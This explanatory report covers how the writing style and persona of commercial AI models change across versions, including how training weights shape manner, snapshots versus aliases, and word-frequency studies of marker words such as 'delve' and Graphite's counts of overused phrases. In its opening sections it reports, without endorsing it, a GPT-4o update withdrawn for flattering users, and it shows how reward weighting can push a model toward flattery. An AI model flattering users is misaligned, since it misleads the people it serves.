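# How the style and persona of commercial AI models change from one released version to the next

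## What can change between two versions, and what kinds of record exist

AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Their developers release new models every few months, and a new model rarely writes quite like the one before it. It may favour different words, give longer answers or take a different tone. A few of these changes became well known. A habit of mentioning goblins spread through several GPT-5 models, and OpenAI traced it to a reward signal in training. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

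A version is a model released under a specific name, such as GPT-5.4, and one developer's successive versions form a model family. A trait is any recurring feature of a model's output, such as an overused word or a tendency to flatter. A persona is the manner a model shows by default, such as warm, blunt or playful.

A tic is a narrower category. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of models from eight developers, defines it as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Using "momentum" nine times in a physics answer is not a tic, because the explanation requires the word. Tics also differ from sycophancy, which means unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise or unwarranted validation of the user. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model can open every reply with the same stock phrase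 while correctly telling people that they are wrong.

An amplified trait is one that training has made stronger or more frequent than it was in the data or model that training started from. Showing that a trait is amplified is much harder than showing that it is a tic, because of how developers make assistants.

### How training sets a model's manner

The developer first pre-trains a network on a huge body of text to predict the next fragment. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any manner and has no settled persona. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two main steps of post-training.

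In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model on example answers. At OpenAI, people write some of these and existing models generate others, so an older model's tendencies can pass directly to its successor.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a prompt. Reward signals score the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses many signals at once. Some measure correctness, helpfulness or safety, one measures whether users like the answer, and another measures whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

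The weight of each signal matters as much to the model's behaviour as the signal itself. OpenAI gives no formula, but the simplest case is a weighted sum. In an invented example, a blunt answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on approval, the blunt answer totals 0.86 and the flattering one 0.81, so training favours bluntness. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals become 0.78 and 0.83, so training favours flattery. This can happen without anyone intending to make the model flattering. Each round of training can also make any word or mannerism that happens to correlate with high scores a little more likely, including in answers where it does no good.

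A researcher therefore needs the training data, the base model, or the model from before the update to prove amplification. Developers of commercial models seldom release these, so outsiders usually compare a version with its predecessor or with human writing. These comparisons can show that a trait is unusually common, but not which stage of training made it common.

Developers have a milder form of the same problem. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Each update combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately, so comparing the model before and after an update cannot show which adjustment caused a change.

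### Three places where the manner can change

New training changes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model itself. That is the slow route.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, is much quicker to change because it only takes a text edit. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the old model the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

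Product settings also shape what people read. Some assistants offer a choice of personalities, some remember earlier conversations, and all limit the length of answers. Two users may get quite different prose from the same weights if one picks a "cheerful" setting and the other keeps the default.

This makes it risky to combine evidence from apps with evidence from an API, which programs use to send requests to a model. An API tester can usually write the system prompt or leave it out, while an app user gets the developer's prompt and often cannot see it. The app may not even disclose which model it uses. In a forum thread about xAI's model Grok 4.7, participants pointed out that the Grok Bot application ran on an undisclosed model that could change over time. In such cases, Wu and colleagues recommend recording only the application's name and the date, which seems right, though it makes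 the observation nearly useless for comparing versions.

### Snapshots, aliases and the MiMo replacement

An API name does not always identify one set of weights. A snapshot is a fixed, dated copy of a model, while an alias is a service name whose model the developer can replace. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed claude-3-7-sonnet-latest as an alias for the snapshot claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219. Anthropic typically moved its aliases to new snapshots within a week of release, and it recommended the dated names to anyone who needed consistent behaviour.

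A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. A later edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* says that names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards are fixed snapshots even though they have no date, and calls the opposite belief a common misconception. At OpenAI, the undated name gpt-5.6 is an alias, and the company's *Changelog* for July 2026 gives its target as gpt-5.6-sol. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest as "model snapshots", despite the word "latest" in their names. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated copy of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour wouldn't change after people had published results on it.

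A company can change a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of electric cars and consumer electronics, did in September 2026. It released its flagship model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on 22 September. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that it had the highest score of any open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At 06:00 Beijing time on 25 September, Xiaomi replaced the model behind the API with a modified one. It published its explanation on 27 September, as Wu and colleagues recount.

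Xiaomi wanted to stop the model from repeating tool calls, the requests that it sends to outside programs. It counted a repetition when one response contained the same tool name with the same arguments more than once. That count doesn't include catchphrases, and Wu and colleagues found no collection of the model's prose that could show whether its style also changed. Still, anyone who gathered answers on both 24 and 26 September has output from two models under one label, and only the timestamps can separate them.

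Another Xiaomi name, mimo-v2-flash, referred to at least four models in under seven months. Xiaomi released the first in December 2025 and updated it on 12 January and 4 February 2026. Xiaomi's *Model Release* notes both times that the name stayed the same. On four benchmarks, the February model's output was between 14 and 30 per cent shorter than the December original's. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the average fell from 26,984 tokens (word fragments) to 18,879. The creative-writing score in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers, rose from 86.2 to 90.4 in January and fell to 85.8 in February. According to the schedule in Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation*, requests for mimo-v2-flash went to mimo-v2.5 from 18 June until the name expired on 30 June.

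From 14 October 2026, Xiaomi answered requests for its previous flagship, mimo-v2.5-pro, with mimo-v2.6-pro. It shut down the old name a week later, as TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026) confirms. Anyone who tried to compare the two versions during that week was therefore comparing the new model with itself.

### Rates, shares and ratios

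Suppose that a tester has pinned down the versions and wants to know whether the word "quietly" has become a tic. Three simple measures are available:

- Rate per 1,000 words = 1,000 × occurrences ÷ total words.
- Share of answers = answers that contain the word at least once ÷ all answers.
- Rate ratio = one rate ÷ another, for example the model's rate ÷ the rate in human writing.

The counts here are invented, with a human rate of 0.2 per 1,000 words as the baseline.

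| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Occurrences of "quietly" | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers with "quietly" | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of answers | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Rate ratio to human text | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Whether the habit grew or shrank between versions A and B depends on the measure. The word's rate, relative to the total number of words, fell by 40 per cent, but the share of answers containing it rose from 30 to 50 per cent. B's answers are two and a half times as long, so each has more chances to include the word. A person who reads one answer a day would see it more often with B. Versions B and C have the same rate, but all of C's occurrences are in five answers, perhaps long stories, and the other 95 contain none.

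The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If the human rate of 0.2 comes from newspapers, version B uses the word six times as often as people do. Fiction writers might use it once per 1,000 words, which would make B's ratio 1.2, a small difference. Ratios for rare words can exaggerate what a reader would notice. If people use a word once in a million words and a model uses it 50 times, the ratio is 50, but a reader of 500-word answers would meet the word about once in 40 answers. These ratios are also sensitive to small changes in the count. If the million-word human sample had contained the word twice, the ratio would have been 25.

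None of these measures separates a tic from a word the answer needed. To do that, Wu and colleagues propose a share that counts an answer only if an annotator judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate. If "quietly" was warranted in 20 of the 50 version B answers that used it, the unwarranted share would be 30 per cent. This measure comes closer to capturing what annoys readers, but it relies on human judgement, and annotators will not always agree.

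Token totals can also combine the final answer with the chain of reasoning that many current models write before it. Xiaomi attributed the February drop in length to more efficient reasoning, so the final answers may have shrunk much less than the totals, or hardly at all.

### Four kinds of record

| Record | Who can see it | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' production traffic | The developer; outsiders get only what it publishes | How often a trait occurs in real use | Traits that nobody thought to count; on its own, whether the model changed or the users' questions did |
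| Controlled prompting of several versions | Anyone with access to the versions | Differences between versions on the same prompts and settings | How often the trait occurs in everyday use; the behaviour of versions no longer on offer |
| Answers collected on comparison platforms | The platform, and researchers once it releases data | Many models' answers to visitors' own prompts, often with votes | Behaviour inside the developer's own app; the cause of a difference |
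| Counts in texts that people publish | Anyone with a large enough collection of texts | How far a word has spread in a field over time | Which version, if any, helped with a given text |

Production traffic is the best record of what people receive, but almost nobody outside the company can check it. The company can also miss things in it. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These all measure whether people like the model, so a trait that people like can go unnoticed.

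Controlled prompting is the most direct way to compare versions, because the tester can keep everything else the same, though doing so takes care. Wu and colleagues want testers to record the exact model name and snapshot, the time, the system prompt, the conversation history, the reasoning setting and the sampling parameters. They warn that the same temperature, a setting for randomness, may produce different degrees of randomness on two services. Even a flawless test only shows how a model responds to the prompts used. If a tester asks for 200 short stories and finds a tic in half of them, that is weak evidence of how often the tic appears when people ask for help with a spreadsheet.

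Comparison platforms fall between the two. A visitor typically sends one prompt to two models and votes for the better answer, so the prompts come from real people, and outsiders can sometimes study the results. But visitors decide for themselves whether to take part, and their questions change over the months. Two versions that appeared on a platform half a year apart may have faced different questions, so a researcher has to match the prompts before drawing conclusions from a difference in style.

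Forum complaints are useful for deciding what to test, but they are not a fifth kind of record. Nobody knows how many satisfied users stayed silent, so complaints can't show how common a problem is. They also conflict. Among the 28 discussions and personal reviews that Wu and colleagues collected, one user found the prose of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models, while a video reviewer praised its writing but still noticed a leftover "AI smell". The user's post did not include full prompts or outputs, and the checked part of the video transcript contained no sample of the writing.

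Published text is the record furthest removed from the models. A word count doesn't distinguish between an author who pasted in a model's paragraph, one who asked a model to tidy the grammar, and one who picked up a word from other people's papers. The great advantage of published text is that collections of scientific abstracts go back well before the first chatbot, so researchers can compare a sudden rise in a word's use with a long period of ordinary human usage.

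## Marker words in published writing: the rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" is the best-known marker word, meaning a word whose unusual frequency suggests that a language model helped write a text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, measured the spread of such words in 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Their method, excess-vocabulary analysis, compares how often a word appears with how often it would be expected to appear based on earlier years. They adapted it from epidemiology, where researchers had estimated the toll of COVID by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

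### How excess-vocabulary analysis works

For each word, the researchers calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They treated "delve" and "delves" as separate words.

Next they needed the share that 2024 would have had without chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they took the change between 2021 and 2022 and assumed that it would continue at the same pace for two more years:

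Expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they treated the change as zero. This keeps the expected share high, so the excess is, if anything, too small. They left 2023 out of the projection because chatbots could already have affected that year's abstracts.

Two measures then compare the projection with what happened:

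- Gap = observed share − expected share
- Ratio = observed share ÷ expected share

The ratio is good for finding rare words, and the gap is good for finding common ones. A word that goes from 0.1 to 1 per cent of abstracts has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points, while a word that goes from 50 to 60 per cent has a ratio of only 1.2 but a gap of 10 points.

In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "delves" was 28.0 times what the earlier trend predicted. For every 28 abstracts with the word, the trend accounts for one and the other 27 are excess. But the word was still uncommon, so the gap between the observed and expected shares was small. As a hypothetical example, if the expected share were 1 in 10,000 abstracts and the observed share 28 in 10,000, the gap would be 0.27 percentage points. The more ordinary word "potential" had a gap of 5.2 points, which makes it far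 more useful for estimating how many authors used a model.

Ratios above 28 had occurred before 2024. An epidemic pushed "zika" to 40.4 in 2017. But the words that rose in 2024 were of a different kind. Kobak and colleagues sorted 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, which name a paper's subject, and style words, without seeing which year each came from. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic literature, they counted 190 excess words, nearly all of them content words such as "respiratory". In 2024 they counted 454, of which 379 were style words. Two-thirds of those style words were verbs, such as "showcasing", whose rise no medical event explains.

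This evidence that models produced the words is still circumstantial. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 20,259 natural language processing papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. "Utilize" became more common relative to "use", and "comprehensive" relative to "good". As a control, they also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, using ten prompts that colleagues and students said they used on their own writing. Some of the words that changed most in the real papers were also among the 100 that best distinguished GPT-3.5's rewrites from the originals.

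### From a word's gap to 13.5 per cent of abstracts

If the gap for "potential" is 5.2 points, and the surplus comes from language models, then models must have processed at least 5.2 per cent of abstracts. A set of words gives a higher figure, because an abstract counts if it contains any one of them. Kobak and colleagues tried two sets that had no words in common. A set of 291 rarer style words, selected automatically using a frequency cut-off, had a gap of 13.6 points. A hand-picked set of ten common words ("across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within") had a gap of 13.4 points. They averaged the two gaps to get their headline estimate that language models processed at least 13.5 per cent of 2024 abstracts. About 1.5 million papers enter PubMed each year, so that is some 200,000 papers.

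The true share is probably well above that. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, set out the arithmetic. Let β be the share of abstracts that a model processed, m the share of those that contain a marker word, and e the share of purely human abstracts that contain one anyway. Then:

Observed share = (1 − β) × e + β × m

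Gap = observed share − e = β × (m − e)

The gap equals β, the share of abstracts that models processed, only if every processed abstract contains a marker and no human abstract does. Otherwise it is smaller. In a hypothetical case where 60 per cent of processed abstracts (m) and 15 per cent of human abstracts (e) contain a marker, a gap of 13.5 points would mean that models had processed 30 per cent of abstracts.

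The bound assumes that people didn't start using the words in their own writing, which can't be ruled out from word counts. Kobak and colleagues expect such borrowing to be a much smaller and slower effect. That seems reasonable for 2024, when the rise was only a year or so old, but less safe with each further year. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own projections and cite some evidence that people have begun to copy the words in speech.

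The method also can't show which model was responsible, and publication delays make the timing uncertain, since authors may have written a paper many months before PubMed listed it.

### Why the models overused these words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, looked for the cause of this overuse in training. They selected words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that appeared more often in abstracts written by GPT-3.5 than in human ones. Both criteria were needed because a word's rise in journals may only reflect a new topic, and a model may overuse a word that never reaches print. Twenty-one focal words, including “delve”, met both criteria.

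They mainly suspect preference training, the form of reinforcement learning in which the reward signal comes from people's choices between answers. If those people slightly preferred grander prose, that would be enough to spread the words that went with it. Juzek and Ward's comparisons between models suggest this explanation, but later writers disagree about how strongly. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, reads them as concluding that preference training is the most likely origin of the overuse, while Wu and colleagues call it only "a plausible contributor".

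The cautious reading looks better, because the most direct test did not confirm the mechanism. Juzek and Ward ran an exploratory experiment on whether people prefer a text because it contains the focal words, and the results were inconclusive, partly because of problems with the method. Participants did seem to become wary when an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", as in "This article delves into". This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence against it, because readers in 2024 could already associate the word with ChatGPT, unlike the people whose choices shaped the early models.

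### The fall of "delve"

By then the word was close to its peak. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, followed it until April 2026 in the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. They divided these into four collections: artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology from the server arXiv, and medicine from medRxiv. For each they calculated a word's average rate per 1,000 words in every month and fitted an interrupted time series:

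y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T + ε

Here y is the month's rate and t is the number of the month. I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures any jump that month. T counts the months since November 2022, so β₃ measures how much steeper or flatter the trend became. ε is the part of the rate that the other terms don't account for. Hubarava and Ineichen report the change in slope per year, in units of the word's standard deviation before ChatGPT.

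For "across", the slope rose by 6.10 such units a year in the AI papers and by 3.10 to 3.88 in the other three collections, all highly significant. For "delve", the estimates were slightly negative and not significant, because the word's use rose sharply and then receded, and a straight line fitted to a rise and fall comes out nearly flat. Hubarava and Ineichen warn that the model can understate temporary changes like this one.

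"Insight" also peaked and fell back. "Underscore" had the largest acceleration of any verb in the medical preprints but no significant change in the three arXiv collections. Kobak and colleagues included both "across" and "insights" in their list of ten common markers, but two years later "across" was still rising while "insights" was falling.

Full papers show a similar rise and fall. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers (115.5 million words) from the 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. The use of words from published lists of AI-typical vocabulary spiked around 2024 and then faded. Words had also become longer and reading ease had fallen, and these changes did not reverse. Both began before any CHI author could have used a chatbot, and Kosch and colleagues conclude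 that language models sped up an old drift towards denser writing. In studies that start in 2018 or 2021, a slow change that was already under way can look like the effect of a model.

The most detailed record of words replacing one another comes from Korea. Lee collected 398,296 Korean-language abstracts from 2,282 journals, from 2018 to August 2026, and projected each word's share from a line through the five years 2018 to 2022. As a check, Lee ran the same analysis on 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any real effect. No style word exceeded its projection by even one percentage point. Nor did anything much happen in 2023. Then one group of words rose and fell back, while another kept rising:

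| Korean expression | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 share ÷ expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "contribute" | 8.2% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 1.6 |
| "important role" | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.2 |
| "suggest, imply" | 7.1% | 13.0% | 21.4% | 4.0 |
| "structural" | 2.8% | 6.9% | 15.1% | 6.0 |
| "mere, simple" | 2.0% | 7.4% | 12.3% | 11.0 |
| "look into" | 5.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.24 |

The last row shows a plain expression that authors used to write and that now appears in about a quarter as many abstracts as the trend predicts. In 2026, "emphasize" fell from 9.0 to 5.5 per cent and "explore" from 5.1 to 3.1 per cent, following a fall in "contribute".

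### Did authors drop the words, or did the models?

One explanation for the fall is that authors kept using the same models but, out of embarrassment, deleted the words that might give them away. Geng and Trotta (2025), as summarised by Kosch and colleagues, found that several marker words dropped sharply in early 2024, once it was clear that language models favoured them. "Significant", which attracted less attention, kept rising. Both trends fit this explanation. Kobak and colleagues had suspected something similar when they found a gap of about 5 points for papers from the United Kingdom and about 20 for those from China and South Korea. Native speakers may use models just as often but be better at spotting and removing unnatural words.

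The rival explanation is that authors moved to newer models that use different words. Lee's study has the better evidence for this because it includes model output as a control. Lee generated 1,437 Korean abstracts with five models. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from LG AI Research, date from 2024. The other three, gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5, belong to the 2026 generation. All the source material came from 2019 articles, so new research topics could not have introduced new words.

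When gpt-4o-mini drafted abstracts from titles, it used "contribute" in 77 per cent of them, "emphasize" in 35 per cent and "explore" in 33 per cent. The two newer OpenAI models used those words in 1 to 6 per cent of theirs. EXAONE, from a different company but the same year as gpt-4o-mini, used "contribute" in 72 per cent. No author edited these drafts, so editing cannot explain the differences. It is also hard to see why Korean academics would start removing an ordinary verb like "contribute" while leaving "suggest" in a fifth of all abstracts.

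The words that replaced them are harder to attribute to newer models. "Suggest" appeared in 27 per cent of the abstracts that gpt-5.6-luna wrote at realistic length, close to the rate in the 2026 journals, but it appeared just as often in abstracts by EXAONE, a 2024 model. gpt-5.6-luna used "structural" in only 2 per cent of its abstracts, compared with 15 per cent in the journals, so something other than that model must explain much of the word's rise.

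Lee cautions that the fall after 2024 may reflect regression to the mean. The receding words were labelled as such because they stood out in 2024, and anything selected for an extreme value tends to be less extreme when measured again. The fall is therefore "consistent with a generation effect" but doesn't establish one. Similarly, if words are selected because one model favours them, most other models will use them less.

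Sampling noise is too small to explain the 4.1-point fall in "contribute". In a sample of 40,000 abstracts, a share of 11.9 per cent has a standard error of less than 0.2 points if the abstracts are independent. The timing also fits regression to the mean poorly, since a word that merely happened to be high in 2024 should have started to fall in 2025, but "contribute" rose by 3.7 points that year. "Important role" behaved more as regression would predict. The possibility of regression weakens the case for a generation effect without removing it, and the contrast between 77 per cent and 1 to 6 per cent still shows that the newer OpenAI models write differently.

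A third possibility, which Hubarava and Ineichen also mention, is that people may have changed what they ask for. Lee had gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.6-luna polish 100 real abstracts from 2019 without changing their content. "Suggest" appeared in 9 of the originals and in 10 and 11 of the polished versions, but in 27 out of 100 abstracts drafted from a title. If authors who used to ask for a grammar check now ask for a first draft, the vocabulary of their field will shift even if the model stays the same.

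The early fall of "delve" looks more like writers avoiding the word, because Geng and Trotta found that it followed publicity. For the Korean words, a change of models is the better explanation. Both could be true at once, and they can reinforce each other, since developers also read complaints. Wu and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI published a note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna that deals with stock terminology. The note came far too late to explain what happened in 2024, but it shows that developers, as well as users, can respond to a word's bad reputation.

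Without a count of "delve" in answers to the same prompts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and their successors, nobody can say how much of the word's fall in journals began in the models. The direct evidence for the English words is narrower. GPT-3.5 wrote both the abstracts behind Juzek and Ward's 21 words and Miletić and Falk's rewritten passages, so these describe a model from the period of the rise. For the newest releases, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of language habits.

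### Why a word list from 2024 undercounts use in 2026

Whichever explanation is right, the fall makes the old words a less reliable measure of how many abstracts models process. The gap is β × (m − e), where β is the share of abstracts that models process, m is the word's frequency in those abstracts, and e is its frequency in human ones. The gap can therefore shrink when m falls, even if β rises. In an invented example, models process 40 per cent of abstracts in 2024, and a listed word appears in 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of human ones, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 points. By 2026 models process 70 per cent of abstracts, but the word appears in only 30 per cent of those, because newer models use it less and authors are warier of it. If the human rate is unchanged, the gap is now 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 points. A researcher who relied on the list would report that model use had declined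 when it had risen by three-quarters.

Something similar happened with the Korean words. Someone who chose "emphasize" and "explore" as markers in 2024 would have found them only 1.2 times as common as expected in 2026, and might have concluded that chatbot use was declining. Lee instead chose the words separately for each year. To keep chance differences from inflating the result, Lee selected the words using half of the journals and measured the gap in the other half. The lower bound was 7.8 per cent in 2024, 20.6 per cent in 2025 and 33.0 per cent in the first eight months of 2026.

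A list of marker words can stay useful for longer if it contains enough words. Holzwarth and colleagues applied the 379 style words from 2024 to 1.19 million full papers from PubMed Central, an open-access archive, and found that almost all the words were still more common in 2025 abstracts than in 2022. They also replaced the gap with a tighter bound. Since m can't exceed 1, β must be at least the gap divided by 1 − e. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts against an expected 33 per cent. That 17-point gap gives a bound of 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25 per cent.

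They then tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with too much statistical uncertainty, and kept the one with the highest bound. The best sets included so many common words that nearly every processed text would contain at least one, which brings m close to 1 and the bound close to the true share. For abstracts, the bound was 31 per cent in 2024 and 68 per cent in December 2025. For full papers, where a model's help with any section counts, the December figure was 89 per cent. With only the 200 rarest words on the list, the December bound for abstracts was 11 per cent. The conspicuous words that made people notice ChatGPT's style are therefore a poor guide to how many authors use it now, and most of the higher estimate comes from plain words such as "these".

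The higher figures depend heavily on the projection. If a set of words appears in 93.6 per cent of abstracts and the projection is 80 per cent, the bound is 13.6 ÷ 20, or 68 per cent. If human writing alone would have reached 85 per cent, the correct answer would be 8.6 ÷ 15, or 57 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated documents and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but this does not test whether the trend from 2018 to 2022 still describes human writing in 2025. They find some support in surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in which over 70 per cent of respondents in mid-2025 said that they used language models for help with writing.

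Lee ran both kinds of estimate on the same Korean abstracts from 2026. The split-half method gave a lower bound of 33.0 per cent, and Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 72.1 per cent.

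## Old habits fade and new ones appear: comparing whole vocabularies

Counting "delve" in a 2026 model's answers would show that the word has gone, but not what the model overuses now. To find that out, researchers need a search that doesn't depend on a list of words chosen in advance. They usually use a parallel corpus, a collection of human texts each paired with a model's text on the same subject. They count every word and phrase in both sets and rank them by rate ratio, which is the model's rate of use divided by the human rate. Because the subjects match, a large ratio probably comes from the way the model writes.

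*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) used this design with 12,000 human texts and six models, giving each model roughly the first 500 words of a text. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) is more useful for comparing successive versions. It compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Graphite's update of 1 October 2026 added Claude Opus 5.5 and used 9,974 of the topics.

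Druck is chief AI officer at Graphite, a digital marketing agency. The French technology site Clubic reports that a writer at Gizmodo advised caution for that reason. But Graphite has published the articles and the lists of overused expressions online, so other researchers can repeat the count.

### How Graphite counts "tells"

According to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*, the models received only summaries of the human articles, which kept them from copying the originals. Graphite then counted three kinds of item:

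- single words, such as "dependable";
- phrases of two or three words, such as "this matters";
- frames, which are patterns with gaps of up to three words. The frame "why _ matters" would match "why the timing matters".

Graphite calls an item a tell if the model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers, after adjusting for the amount of text, and it is common enough to count. Tells are a broader category than tics because nobody checks whether the sentence needed the expression. Druck found nearly 13,000 tells across the nine models.

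### What changed between versions

GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the tells found in either model, 45 per cent appeared in both. Those tells make up a larger proportion of Astra's total. If Sol had 3,600 tells, the models would share about 2,270, or 61 per cent of Astra's. About 1,430 of Astra's tells would be new, and about 1,330 of Sol's would have disappeared. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

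The Claude figures come from Graphite's update and from Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*:

| | Tells | Divergence from human word use | Mannered-prose score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3,746 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,059 | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,666 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,548 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | just under 3,700 | 0.101 | |
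| GPT-6 Astra | about 3,700 | 0.109 | 7.91 |
| Human articles | | | 6.65 |

The number of tells fell by only 4 per cent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. This is a net figure, so the model could have lost 118 tells and gained none, or lost a thousand and gained almost as many. The examples suggest that new tells replaced at least some of the old ones. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 did, while Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often.

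According to Punto Informatico, Druck told TechCrunch that he thinks developers remove the most obvious tics, others appear, and the total stays about the same. That fits the two GPT models better than the Claude models. Claude's count of tells fell by 18, 13 and 4 per cent over the three steps in the table, leaving Opus 5.5 with about a third fewer than Opus 4. The decline may be levelling off, but one small step isn't enough to be sure.

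Druck also tracked 11 well-known signs of AI writing, including formulaic endings. Their average strength fell by between 21 and 50 per cent, depending on the model family. *How to spot AI writing*, an *Economist* article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. The magazine asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its own articles from summaries, then compared 55,940 sentences. The chatbots no longer used "delve", and the words they overused had changed with software updates.

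Each family also has its own habits, and in Druck's data 65 per cent of tells were unique to one family. Claude Opus 5 wrote "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people did. Gemini models favoured intensifiers such as "absolutely". In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written a text. It was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing. This accuracy is good evidence that the models write differently, but it doesn't show which habits distinguish them. The classifier may also need retraining after a release, if two successive GPT models can each have more than a thousand tells the other lacks.

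### Closer to human word use, with almost as many tells

Graphite's other main measure compares all the single words in a model's articles with those in the human articles. Clubic identifies this measure as the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

A vocabulary of two words is enough to show how it works. Suppose that people choose "help" 90 per cent of the time and "assist" 10 per cent, while a model chooses each half the time. The average of the two distributions is 70 per cent "help" and 30 per cent "assist". The next step is to measure how far each side is from that average. For each word, take its share, multiply it by the logarithm of that share divided by the average share, and add up the results:

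People: 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.3) = 0.168

Model: 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.3) = 0.126

Divergence = (0.168 + 0.126) ÷ 2 = 0.147

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two sides use words at identical rates and 1 if they have no words in common. If the next version used "help" 80 per cent of the time, the divergence would be 0.014. The gap from human use would have shrunk by three-quarters, from 40 points to 10, but the divergence would have fallen by nine-tenths. For small gaps, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap.

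Graphite found that Claude's divergence fell by 19 per cent, from 0.064 in Opus 5 to 0.052 in Opus 5.5. If every word's gap shrank in the same proportion, each gap shrank by about 10 per cent. GPT's divergence rose from 0.101 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 in GPT-6 Astra.

Claude's divergence fell much more than its number of tells, partly because common words dominate the divergence. In an invented example, people use "the" 60 times per 1,000 words and a model uses it 50 times. The model's rate is 0.83 times the human one, so "the" is far from being a tell, but it adds 0.000328 to the divergence. In the same example, people use "dependable" twice per million words and the model uses it 46 times. That is 23 times the human rate, the ratio Graphite found for this word in Opus 5.5, but it adds only 0.000018. If the next version used "the" 58 times per 1,000 words, it could pick up 17 new words as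 overused as "dependable" and still have a lower divergence.

The other reason is that Graphite calculates the divergence from single words, so it doesn't account for phrases. "This matters" was 116 times as common in Opus 5.5's writing as in the human articles, but a model could produce that pattern while using each word at an ordinary rate.

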